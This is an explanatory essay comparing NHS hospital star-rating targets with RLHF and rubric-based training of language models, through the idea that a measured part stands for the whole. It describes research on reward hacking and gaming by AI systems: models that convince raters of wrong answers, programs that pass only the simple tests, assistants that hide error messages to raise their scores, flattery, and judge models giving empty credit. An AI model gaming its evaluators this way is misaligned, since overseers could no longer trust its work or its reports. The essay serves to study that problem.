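# The synecdoche assumption in public targets and in AI training from human feedback

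## How hospital targets and human-feedback training score performance

The synecdoche assumption is that performance on the measured part of a job adequately represents performance on the whole job. Governments rely on it when they run public services by numerical targets. AI developers rely on it when they train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to give answers that people or automatic scorers rate highly. It can fail in similar ways in both settings. One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which no target counted. A language model can learn to write a program that passes the two simple tests a rater would probably try but fails the harder ones.

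Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, took the word "synecdoche" from rhetoric, where it means letting a part stand for the whole, as when a farmer counts cattle by the head. They argued that government by targets also assumes that gaming stays acceptably low. Gaming means raising the measured result in ways that defeat its purpose or harm what is not measured, which they describe with the quoted phrase "hitting the target and missing the point." When a manager meets a target in a way that harms important work the target does not count, as at the eye clinic, one of their cases, the result is an output distortion. A manager who games a target usually knows it, but gaming by a language model does not imply intent, because training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent regardless of how they got their scores.

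A target regime works as a control loop, which Bevan and Hood break into three steps: stating the desired result in advance and in measurable form, monitoring performance against it, and attaching consequences to the measurement. A thermostat does the same with a set temperature, a thermometer and a boiler. Both respond only to what is measured, so a thermostat in the hall will keep the hall at 20 degrees even if the bedrooms are freezing.

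There are decent reasons to govern by targets. A minister cannot watch every ward, and Bevan and Hood treat some form of indirect control as necessary in any complex system. Targets often appealed to managers as well, because the alternative was frequently conflicting and half-stated objectives under which they would fail whatever they did.

### The English star ratings

Tony Blair's Labour government built a loop of this kind for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It attached performance targets to departmental budgets in 1998, and from 2001 it published annual "star ratings" for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The ratings covered acute hospitals in 2001, added ambulance services in 2002, and applied to every type of trust from 2003 until they ended in 2005 (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services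 for emergency calls*). By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations.

Ministers made the most important choice, which was to select the key targets. An independent regulator, the Commission for Health Improvement, developed the indicators and published the ratings. The health minister John Hutton described this arrangement in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard 2003).

The system combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score for each trust, from zero to three stars. A few key targets had the most influence on the score, and for hospitals the most prominent of these concerned waiting times. The remaining indicators made up what the government called a "balanced scorecard". Under the 2004–05 rules for ambulance services, for example, a service had to reach 75% of its category A calls (emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. A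 service that reached only 65 to 74% had "underachieved" and received two penalty points, while one below 65% had "significantly underachieved" and received six. Four points meant one star and six meant none, so a service at 64% received no stars, however well it did on the scorecard.

Hospital trusts could also receive no stars. Public Finance's *More hospitals boost performance* reports a complaint from the Portsmouth hospital trust, which got no stars in the second year of the ratings despite meeting six of its nine key targets. It fell short on two-week waits for cancer patients, cancelled operations and its budget. If something like the ambulance tariff applied to hospitals that year, three ordinary shortfalls at two points each would have been exactly enough to leave it with no stars. The rules for higher ratings were less clear. Bevan and Hamblin cite critics who found the line between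 two and three stars arcane, and the method so complex that a trust could struggle to understand why its own rating had changed.

Bevan and Hood call the NHS system of targets, rewards and penalties "targets and terror". Every trust had a share in a £155 million performance fund, but according to *UK Government action to improve performance in English NHS hospitals* (2002), only the best trusts could freely spend theirs on services and staff rewards. The NHS Modernisation Agency, an outside body, decided how to spend the poor performers' shares. Three-star trusts also gained "earned autonomy", which meant lighter inspection and oversight. Chief executives of poorly rated trusts could lose their jobs. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives soon lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, a newspaper with a circulation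 of more than three million, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of that year's nine zero-rated acute hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!". Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they went out in uniform.

Bevan and Hamblin make a good case that the star rating system needed a single score. They cite Judith Hibbard's hypothesis that performance measurement changes behaviour only if it ranks organisations, its results circulate widely, the public can easily understand them, and later reports show whether performance has improved. In a controlled experiment in Wisconsin, Hibbard's group found that hospitals whose quality results it published made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals that received their results privately or received no report. Managers of the hospitals in the public report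 correctly expected that a bad result would not lose them patients, but they acted because they cared about their hospital's reputation. Star ratings met all of Hibbard's conditions, and "no stars" fits in a newspaper headline more easily than 50 indicators do. A single rating had more influence for this reason, but it also hid most of the detail, including which targets a trust had missed and by how much.

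### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training a language model involves a similar compression, because the usual method of optimisation needs one number for each answer. Most people can tell which of two replies to a worried student is more helpful, but hardly anyone could write a rule that picks the better one every time. In such cases, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the number by collecting people's judgments and training a second model to predict them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

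Training from human feedback starts with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave one large base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an act of Congress on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Developers first fine-tune the base model on examples of questions with good answers, until it replies in the right form. From then on, throughout training, the model is called the policy.

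People called raters then judge the policy's outputs. A rater typically sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model adapted to produce a score instead of text. The common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, predicts the rater's choice from the gap between two scores. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices.

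The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates several answers to each of a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats without any rater needing to look at the new answers. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the quantity that training maximises as the average reward minus β times this drift, where developers choose the value of β. Lambert explains that such a penalty is needed because the reward is "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimised too hard for it can get worse by the standards its developers care about.

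Human-feedback training has all three steps of the control loop. The raters' comparisons, used to train the reward model, define the desired result in measurable form. The reward model monitors performance by scoring every answer. The consequence is a change to the parameters, which depends only on the score, just as a boiler's output depends only on the thermometer reading.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct. Language models now also do much of the rating that people used to do, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and one from a leading AI model less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's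 are consistent but more biased, so the model's errors tend to point the same way.

### True quality, the rater's judgment and the training score

"Reward" can refer to at least three things here. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the source of the program with the two simple tests, uses a separate symbol for each.

True quality (R*) is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Assessing it usually takes experts, often several, with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every output in a large training run.

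Developers use raters' judgments because they are practical to collect. Each judgment normally comes from one person working under time pressure, who takes shortcuts and overlooks subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, flattered them or ran long. Each of these weaknesses creates a blind spot, a quality that an evaluator does not look at, cannot see or regularly misjudges.

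The training score is the automatic number that stands in for the rater while the policy learns. In ordinary RLHF it comes from a reward model trained on the rater's judgments, so it carries over the rater's blind spots. It is also likely to have errors of its own, especially for kinds of answer that no rater saw.

Two substitutions separate what the developers want from what the policy receives. The rater stands in for the truth, and the reward model stands in for the rater. Either substitution can fail, and the result is called reward hacking, in which the training score rises while the quality it was meant to represent stalls or falls. The consequences depend on which substitution failed. If the policy exploits an error that belongs to the reward model alone, people who read the outputs can see that they are poor and reject them. If it exploits a blind spot that the reward model shares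 with the raters, the raters' approval rises along with the training score, and an ordinary check by human readers will not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues consider the second case more harmful. They also expect it to be harder to bring about, because the policy never receives the raters' verdicts on its new answers and would have to learn tricks that carry over from the reward model to people. They think it could still happen because the reward model got its weaknesses from people.

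### Rubrics and judge models

Rubric-based training replaces the single overall score with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. A language model, called the judge model, checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted sum of the results is the training score.

In some versions, the judge sees only one criterion at a time, which *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls pointwise judging. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The others are looser principles about style, coherence and interest. A rubric like this is far easier to inspect than a single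 number from a reward model, which Shan and Shao count among the main attractions of rubrics. But the criteria still cover only some of the qualities of a good answer. Only one mentions accuracy, and it combines accuracy with clarity and organisation, so a judge could be generous to a well-written paragraph about an artefact that does not exist.

Adding up the verdicts also compresses performance into one score, as the star ratings did. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of success can earn the same reward. If a rubric gives five points for the correct diagnosis, three for a clear explanation and two for a sympathetic tone, an answer with only the right diagnosis scores five, and so does a clear and sympathetic answer with the wrong one. The star ratings were stricter here, because a good scorecard could not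 cancel six penalty points on a key target.

Developers who use this method usually want a separate rubric for each prompt. That is a lot of writing, so they often have another language model do it, with instructions on what makes a good criterion. People may then write only those instructions and never judge an answer, and the training score no longer imitates any particular rater.

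## What it means to let a measured part stand for the whole

The eye clinic that delayed follow-up visits may have accurately recorded how long its new patients waited, but the harm came from what the record left out. A clinic that falsified its waiting times would have a different problem, because its record would cover the right thing inaccurately. Bevan and Hood distinguish these two failures in their account of the synecdoche assumption.

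### Dials and tin openers

Bevan and Hood divide everything an organisation does into two domains. Alpha (α) is the part ministers choose as the priority, and beta (β) is the rest, which still matters, but less. In a hospital, α might be prompt and effective treatment, while β might include the food and the car park.

The government then needs indicators of performance in α, and these vary a lot in quality. Bevan and Hood cite a 1995 book by Carter, Klein and Day, which describes most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials". A dial can be read for an answer, as a fuel gauge can, while a tin opener only gives people a reason to investigate.

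Dials cover one part of α, and tin openers cover another that is usually larger. Bevan and Hood count a hospital's crude death rate as a tin opener at best. A high rate can be a false alarm, because a hospital with excellent surgeons may take the sickest patients in its region. The rate can also fail to reveal a dangerous surgeon if most of the hospital's patients were fairly healthy before treatment. It is probably useful to an inspector deciding which hospitals to visit, but a minister who uses it to award stars will sometimes punish the wrong hospital.

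The remaining part of α has no usable data. For the English health service, Bevan and Hood place much of clinical effectiveness (whether treatment made patients better) here, because the data were expensive and difficult to collect. This part is separate from β, which covers what ministers decided to care about less. Effectiveness was a high priority but had no good measure. Waiting times looked much more like a dial, though even they proved less reliable than they seemed.

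### Omission and measurement error

A target regime depends on two conditions. The omission condition is that leaving out β and the part of α without usable data does no harm. The measurement condition is that the available measures are an adequate basis for judging the rest of α. Bevan and Hood allow either the dials alone or the dials and tin openers together to meet the measurement condition.

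A government that distrusts its tin openers can drop them and rely on the dials, but then it has no measure of whatever the tin openers covered. Counting death rates towards star ratings penalises hospitals with very sick patients, but if death rates are left out, a hospital can keep its stars despite deaths it should have prevented. The government can accept measurement error or leave some things unmeasured, but it can't avoid both by choosing differently from the same set of indicators.

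Bevan and Hood add that governing by targets assumes that the distribution of performance does not matter. Two hospitals might each deal with 98% of emergency patients within four hours, but the remaining 2% might wait five hours at one hospital, while at the other they are mostly confused elderly people who wait all night.

A measured part can misrepresent the whole even when nobody cheats. Bevan and Hood keep their assumption about gaming separate and point out that the conditions on measurement would be demanding even if nobody gamed the system. Honest staff can still record the wrong time because a computer is old, or neglect a ward that nobody asks about.

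### Four hospitals that report 98 per cent

Suppose four hospitals each see 10,000 emergency patients in three months. The government wants these patients to get prompt treatment, so it sets a target for the share who leave the accident and emergency department (A&E) within four hours. All four hospitals report 98%. The government does not collect the other figures in this invented example.

| Hospital | Reported as leaving A&E within four hours | Actually left within four hours | Started treatment within four hours | Ward patients who got their medicines on time |
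|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| B | 98% | 98% | 96% | 70% |
| C | 98% | 98% | 74% | 95% |
| D | 98% | 86% | 84% | 95% |

All is well at Hospital A. Hospital B met the target by moving nurses from the wards to A&E, and three in ten ward patients now get their medicines late. Hospital C has opened an "assessment lounge" next to A&E. Staff move patients there shortly before the four hours are up, which stops the clock, but many patients are still waiting for treatment. At Hospital D, only 8,600 patients left in time, and staff altered the records of another 1,200.

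These are the four situations that Bevan and Hood say are possible when an organisation reports that it has met its targets: real success, success at the expense of something unmeasured, a target met without achieving its purpose, and failure hidden by manipulated data. They argue that a government cannot tell them apart unless it knows how its managers are inclined to behave. The government in this example has only the first column of figures, which is the same in every row.

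Hospital B fails the omission condition. Its A&E figures are true, so a more accurate clock would not help, but counting late medicines would immediately reveal the problem. Hospital D fails the measurement condition. The government could add twenty more indicators and still believe the false one, but an auditor who asked a few hundred patients how long they had waited would probably notice that it was wrong.

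Hospital C is harder to classify because its clock is accurate and its records are honest. But the government chose the four-hour figure as a sign of prompt treatment, and at least 2,400 patients counted as successes without being treated within four hours. Judged by the figure's purpose, these were false positives. The government treated the figure as a measure of prompt treatment when it was only a reason to investigate further, so C is also mainly a failure of measurement.

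### Human raters as measuring instruments

Bevan and Hood were writing about public services, not AI, but their scheme fits human feedback fairly well if the rater takes the place of the hospital clock. The rater can check some qualities of an answer in the time given, and for these the rater works as a dial. The rater judges others by cues, such as a confident tone or a row of citations, and for these the rater's verdict is a tin opener. Qualities that the rater has no means of checking correspond to the part of α without usable data. Qualities that nobody asked the rater about are roughly β.

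Raters can reliably check fewer qualities than one might hope. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark AI-written texts for ten kinds of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused the request and 0.64 on whether the text contained a factual error. A refusal is obvious at a glance, while finding a factual error takes work. Raters can agree and all be wrong, but when they often disagree about a quality, their ratings are a poor measure of it.

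Expertise helps less than one would expect. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on the specialists' own questions about their fields. The study hid claims with known answers among the rest, and specialists had to pass this hidden test to receive full payment. Working without help, they got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Over four further rounds they reviewed evidence from AI systems that disagreed with the existing verdicts, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. The claims were as hard as before, so the help available evidently makes a large difference to what a rater can check.

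Confidence is the best example of a cue. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks, which they admit are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' checks found fewer. A rater who relies on tone therefore misses real errors in confident answers and becomes suspicious of hesitant answers that are fine.

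Citations may work in a similar way. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes from a public website where people compared answers by models with web search. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes (coefficient 0.285), and the association was nearly as strong for citations to irrelevant pages (0.273). These correlations don't show that the irrelevant citations won the votes, but they suggest that many voters noticed the presence of a link more than its contents.

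Other raters have different habits. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed more than 12,000 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. These raters preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, expert raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Raters could spot such a mismatch without opening the sources, so this does not prove that anyone opened them. Still, these results mean that whether a quality is a dial or a tin opener depends on the rater.

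### When the rater has to guess

Even a careful expert cannot judge some qualities, because the facts are hidden or have not happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The customer, played by another language model, rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. If the chatbot said a television had 8K resolution, the customer could find out whether this was true only after giving the rating and buying the television.

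Work that no indicator covers adds nothing to a hospital's star rating, but in human feedback, a rater who cannot see something usually guesses, and the guess goes into the score.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this mathematically. In the paper's model, the rater sees only part of what an AI system did and considers everything the system could have done that would have produced that part. The rater then values the work at the average of the true values of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

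In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −5. A rater who sees an error message gives the installation −5. A rater who sees a clean log might think there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, and so give it 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. Hiding the message therefore raises the assistant's score by 13.5 points, even though the software is still broken.

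Hospital managers have little reason to fake good results in an area that nobody measures. In training from human feedback, however, a policy can gain a lot by making the unseen part of its work look good, because the rater estimates that part from what is visible. So when there is no usable data on a quality, raters tend to judge it by cues.

### What nobody asked the rater

Developers decide what raters judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites a team at Google DeepMind that asked raters whether answers broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. A rater who correctly judges whether an answer breaks that rule provides no information about whether the rest of the answer is true or useful.

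The match with β is loose because β contains things that ministers considered and ranked lower, while a rater's instructions can omit a quality that is hard to put into words or that nobody thought of. Rubrics make this easy to see. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted nearly 13,000 rubric criteria by what they rewarded. Criteria that gave credit for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that checked that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent carried only 8.6%. The facts that a good medical answer should contain are much easier to list than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

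Mahmoud and colleagues also separated the two conditions by experiment. To find measurement error, they gave the same answers and rubrics to the judge model used in training and to a panel of three stronger models, then looked for criteria that the training judge had credited and the panel had rejected. To find omissions, they had strong judges compare answers using the rubric and then without it. In one medical run, the training judge applied the rubric reasonably well, but the rubric left out too much. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

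The opposite failure also occurs, where the criterion is right but the judge scores it wrongly. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "Vacuous Credit" when a judge model scores an answer highly on a criterion because of empty assurances, although the answer lacks the content the criterion requires.

Raters have to decide what to pay attention to even when an open question such as "which answer is better?" lets them consider anything. When Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group for overall scores based on whatever criteria they thought important, refusals lowered the scores most, and factual errors had much less effect. Developers can't see what such raters left out, because there is no list of criteria to check.

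### The reward model as an extra layer

The A&E clock in the example times real patients. Training from human feedback adds a reward model, a layer that hospitals lack. Using one is a bit like replacing the clock with software trained to imitate a receptionist's guesses about how long patients have waited.

This also requires the imitation to be good. More comparisons from raters can help improve it, but they cannot correct the raters' mistakes. Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, ordinary human-feedback training favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater, even with unlimited comparisons.

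A rater may also have had no view about two answers until asked to compare them, whereas a patient's wait has a length whether or not anyone times it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters commonly lack a prior view when the judgment concerns values. Raters may also understand the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a reward model that learns only the majority verdict cannot distinguish a firm consensus from a few indifferent choices.

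### Why convincing wrong answers are mainly a measurement failure

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters had to judge whether an answer or a program was correct, and they earned more when they judged correctly. Correctness was therefore in α and had a measure, which gave a false positive whenever a rater approved a wrong answer. A model that convinced these raters without being correct thus differs from the eye clinic, which succeeded on what was counted while neglecting what mattered. The closest of the four hospitals is D, where the record was also false, but in the experiment nobody tampered with the record and the raters entered the wrong verdict in good faith.

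The two cases may need different remedies. The eye clinic's target would have worked better if someone had also counted follow-up visits. Adding "accuracy" to the raters' instructions would not help, because it was already the only item on them. The raters would need better ways to judge accuracy, such as more time or harder tests.

It is useful to distinguish omissions from measurement errors because a missing question and a badly answered one need different repairs. In a sense, every measurement error is also an omission, since a rater who misses a bug has failed to look at the line that contains it. But the distinction depends on what the people running the system asked for.

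Omission still played some part in the experiment. One of the reward models learned from votes on a public website, where people chose which of two answers they preferred without being asked specifically about correctness. For programming, the training score counted only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34, so failing the others did not lower the policy's score. But Wen and colleagues chose that rule because raters in a pilot study, who could write as many tests as they liked in the time allowed, wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones.

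## Why optimisation takes effort away from what is not measured

A partial measure can be harmless as long as nothing depends on it. If the government doesn't pay schools by test results, the results may be a fair guide to the rest of a school's work, because good teachers tend to be good at most of their job. Once pay depends on the results, teachers have a reason to spend more time on the tested subjects, and they may take that time from the rest of their work. Around 1990, economists worked out the conditions under which this leaves the employer worse off, and AI researchers have since adapted the argument to machines.

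### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who hires a worker for a job with several tasks. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer cannot see the effort, only signals of the results, which may be noisy or missing, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals. The worker dislikes risk, so an employer who ties pay to a noisy signal has to pay extra to make up for the uncertainty. The worker enjoys work up to a certain amount and finds it unpleasant beyond that. For a fixed wage, the worker will do that amount and divide it among the tasks however the employer asks.

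One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a standard test can measure, and thinking skills, which it can't. The tasks are substitutes if more time on one makes time on the other more costly to the teacher, as when both have to fit into the same school day. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for basic skills comes down to

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the school of one more hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more hour on thinking skills, and d is the number of hours of thinking skills that the teacher gives up for each extra hour on basic skills. A noisy test makes the best bonus smaller still.

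Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth £10 to the school and displaces half an hour on thinking skills. If thinking skills are worth £12 an hour, the best bonus is £4, whereas a school that considered only basic skills would pay £10. If thinking skills are worth £20 an hour, the best bonus is zero, even with a flawless test, because each extra hour on basic skills adds £10 and loses £10. Above £20, the formula gives a penalty for good results, but teachers could avoid it by getting bad results on purpose, so zero is probably the practical limit.

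The answer reverses if the tasks are complements, that is, if work on one makes the other easier. If each extra hour on basic skills leads the teacher to add half an hour on thinking skills, d is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to £16, more than basic skills alone would justify. So the case against rewarding the measured task depends on how the tasks interact, which we have to find out by looking at the job.

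Holmström and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, about a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and without care the job is worthless. The builder finds an hour spent on either equally tiring. Under a fixed fee, the builder does as much work as they are happy to do and divides it as the client wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder earns more from an hour spent on punctuality than from an hour spent on care, and so stops taking care. A fixed fee is therefore best for the client, even if the builder does not mind risk.

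Real builders have pride and a reputation to protect, so they are unlikely to respond to a tiny bonus in this way. But the result may help explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, while commercial building contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do. Holmström and Milgrom admit that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the plans.

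An employer who wants more of a task that is hard to measure can therefore pay for it directly, however poor the measure, or pay less for whatever competes with it (Holmström, 2016, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel prize lecture). The lecture also covers the case where a single measure responds both to useful work and to a worthless activity. At the bank Wells Fargo, for example, which measured branch managers' performance daily, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. The measurement condition failed because the sales figure counted fake accounts as sales. When a measure also rewards worthless activity, a weaker reward is again better, though not necessarily zero.

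### Optimising two attributes out of four

A worker on a fixed wage still does some of the unmeasured work. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a machine without this habit. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which people value. They assume that each attribute has a floor, or lowest possible value, and that limited resources prevent all of them from rising together indefinitely. The designers give the machine a proxy, or stand-in, for what they want, but the proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

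Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that rises with every attribute it includes. If the optimisation process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

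This result is less bad than it sounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it unsurprising and add that it "may not even be suboptimal". The lowest level an attribute can reach can be quite tolerable, and some attributes may be worth sacrificing.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely difficult to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

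In this example, no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes have a value of 5, which uses all the resources (4 × 5² = 100). A machine that maximises the proxy instead spends all the resources on revenue and engagement, raising each to about 7.07 and leaving diversity and well-being at zero. Utility is then about 14.1.

Utility may well rise before it falls. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. Revenue and engagement are easy to improve at first, so if the two attributes in each pair move together, utility climbs to 20 when all four reach 5. It then drops to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so it doesn't show the designers when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and find that utility eventually ends below its starting level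 whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

The floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Theorem 2 deals with cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It depends on a condition called compactness, which roughly means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, the floor of an omitted attribute can be set low enough that fully optimising the proxy leaves utility below that level.

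Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. Each further unit of revenue does people less good and takes more resources away from everything else, so a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually becomes a bad one. The machine will keep making that trade if well-being can keep falling.

The theorem describes where optimisation ends if designers never change the proxy or stop the machine. It does not estimate how long the early gains last. It also assumes that the machine measures the attributes in the proxy without error, so all the harm comes from leaving other attributes out.

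### Effort and the training score

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to the evaluation of AI systems. The AI system divides a limited budget of effort among the qualities of an answer, only some of which the evaluation covers. "Effort" is partly a metaphor, but computation and answer length are both limited. The model requires only that the system behave as if it were dividing a budget to maximise a weighted sum of qualities.

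The weights in that sum are called effective weights:

- for a measured quality, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the quality matters to the developers, and r is its weight in the score. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's drive that comes from the score. The rest comes from the developers' real aims, to the extent that the system has absorbed them. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

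A quality's distortion index is its effective weight divided by its true weight. Every unmeasured quality has the same index, 1 − λ, which is lower than that of any measured quality. It follows (Proposition 1) that the system never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the ideal division of the same budget would, and usually puts in less. The overall division of effort differs from the ideal, and the true value of the result is lower.

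The loss can be large. Suppose an answer has two qualities, each with a true weight of 1, and the score measures only one of them, at that weight. The total effort available is 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If 80% of the drive comes from the score and 20% from the true goal, the effective weights are 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for the measured quality and 0.2 for the unmeasured one. The best division of effort is in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.04, so about 96% of the effort goes to the measured quality.

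| Share of drive from the score | Effort on the measured quality | Measured quality (the score) | Unmeasured quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 80% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 95% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

When a system gets 80% of its drive from the score, the score rises from 0.71 to 0.98 and true value falls from 1.41 to 1.18. When it gets half its drive from the score, true value falls by only about 5%, even though unmeasured quality falls by more than a third.

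Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to a quality, which is much harder with an employer's informal judgment. If they can also estimate how much each quality matters, they can compute the index before releasing a system. Wang and Huang use the index to explain why AI systems flatter users. If a reward model gives too much weight to users' satisfaction and too little to accuracy, training will favour pleasing answers over correct ones.

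The index is less informative than Wang and Huang suggest, because it gives every unmeasured quality the same value and so can't help developers decide which omission to worry about most. They also state that, when returns are the same for every quality, a measured quality gets more than its ideal effort only if its index is above 1. The example contradicts this. The measured quality has an index of exactly 1, yet it gets 96% of the effort when the ideal is 50%, because it receives the effort withdrawn from the other quality. The index still ranks the two qualities correctly.

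They expect the problem to get worse as developers give AI systems more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and many pairs add something new to check, such as whether the system passes the right search result to its calculator. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero. But this share counts all qualities equally, and an evaluation that covers the few most important ones might miss very little of the value.

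### Worse than the ideal or worse than before

Proposition 1 compares a system with the best possible use of the same budget. Developers deciding whether to train a model usually want to compare it with the model they already have. A trained model can fall far short of the ideal and still be a clear improvement on the existing one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the second comparison to define reward hacking. The proxy must first correlate with true reward under some base policy. In ordinary human driving, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then makes true reward lower than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J(π\*) < J(π_ref), where J is expected true reward, π\* is the policy that maximises the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy.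 The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, where judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers, is closer to this test than to Proposition 1.

In the recommendation example, whether optimisation lowers utility depends on the starting point. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, optimisation lowers utility from 16 to 14.1. But a badly designed site might start with only 3 of each attribute, a total of 12, and leave most of its resources unused. Fully optimising the same proxy would then raise utility to 14.1, even though it would wipe out diversity and well-being.

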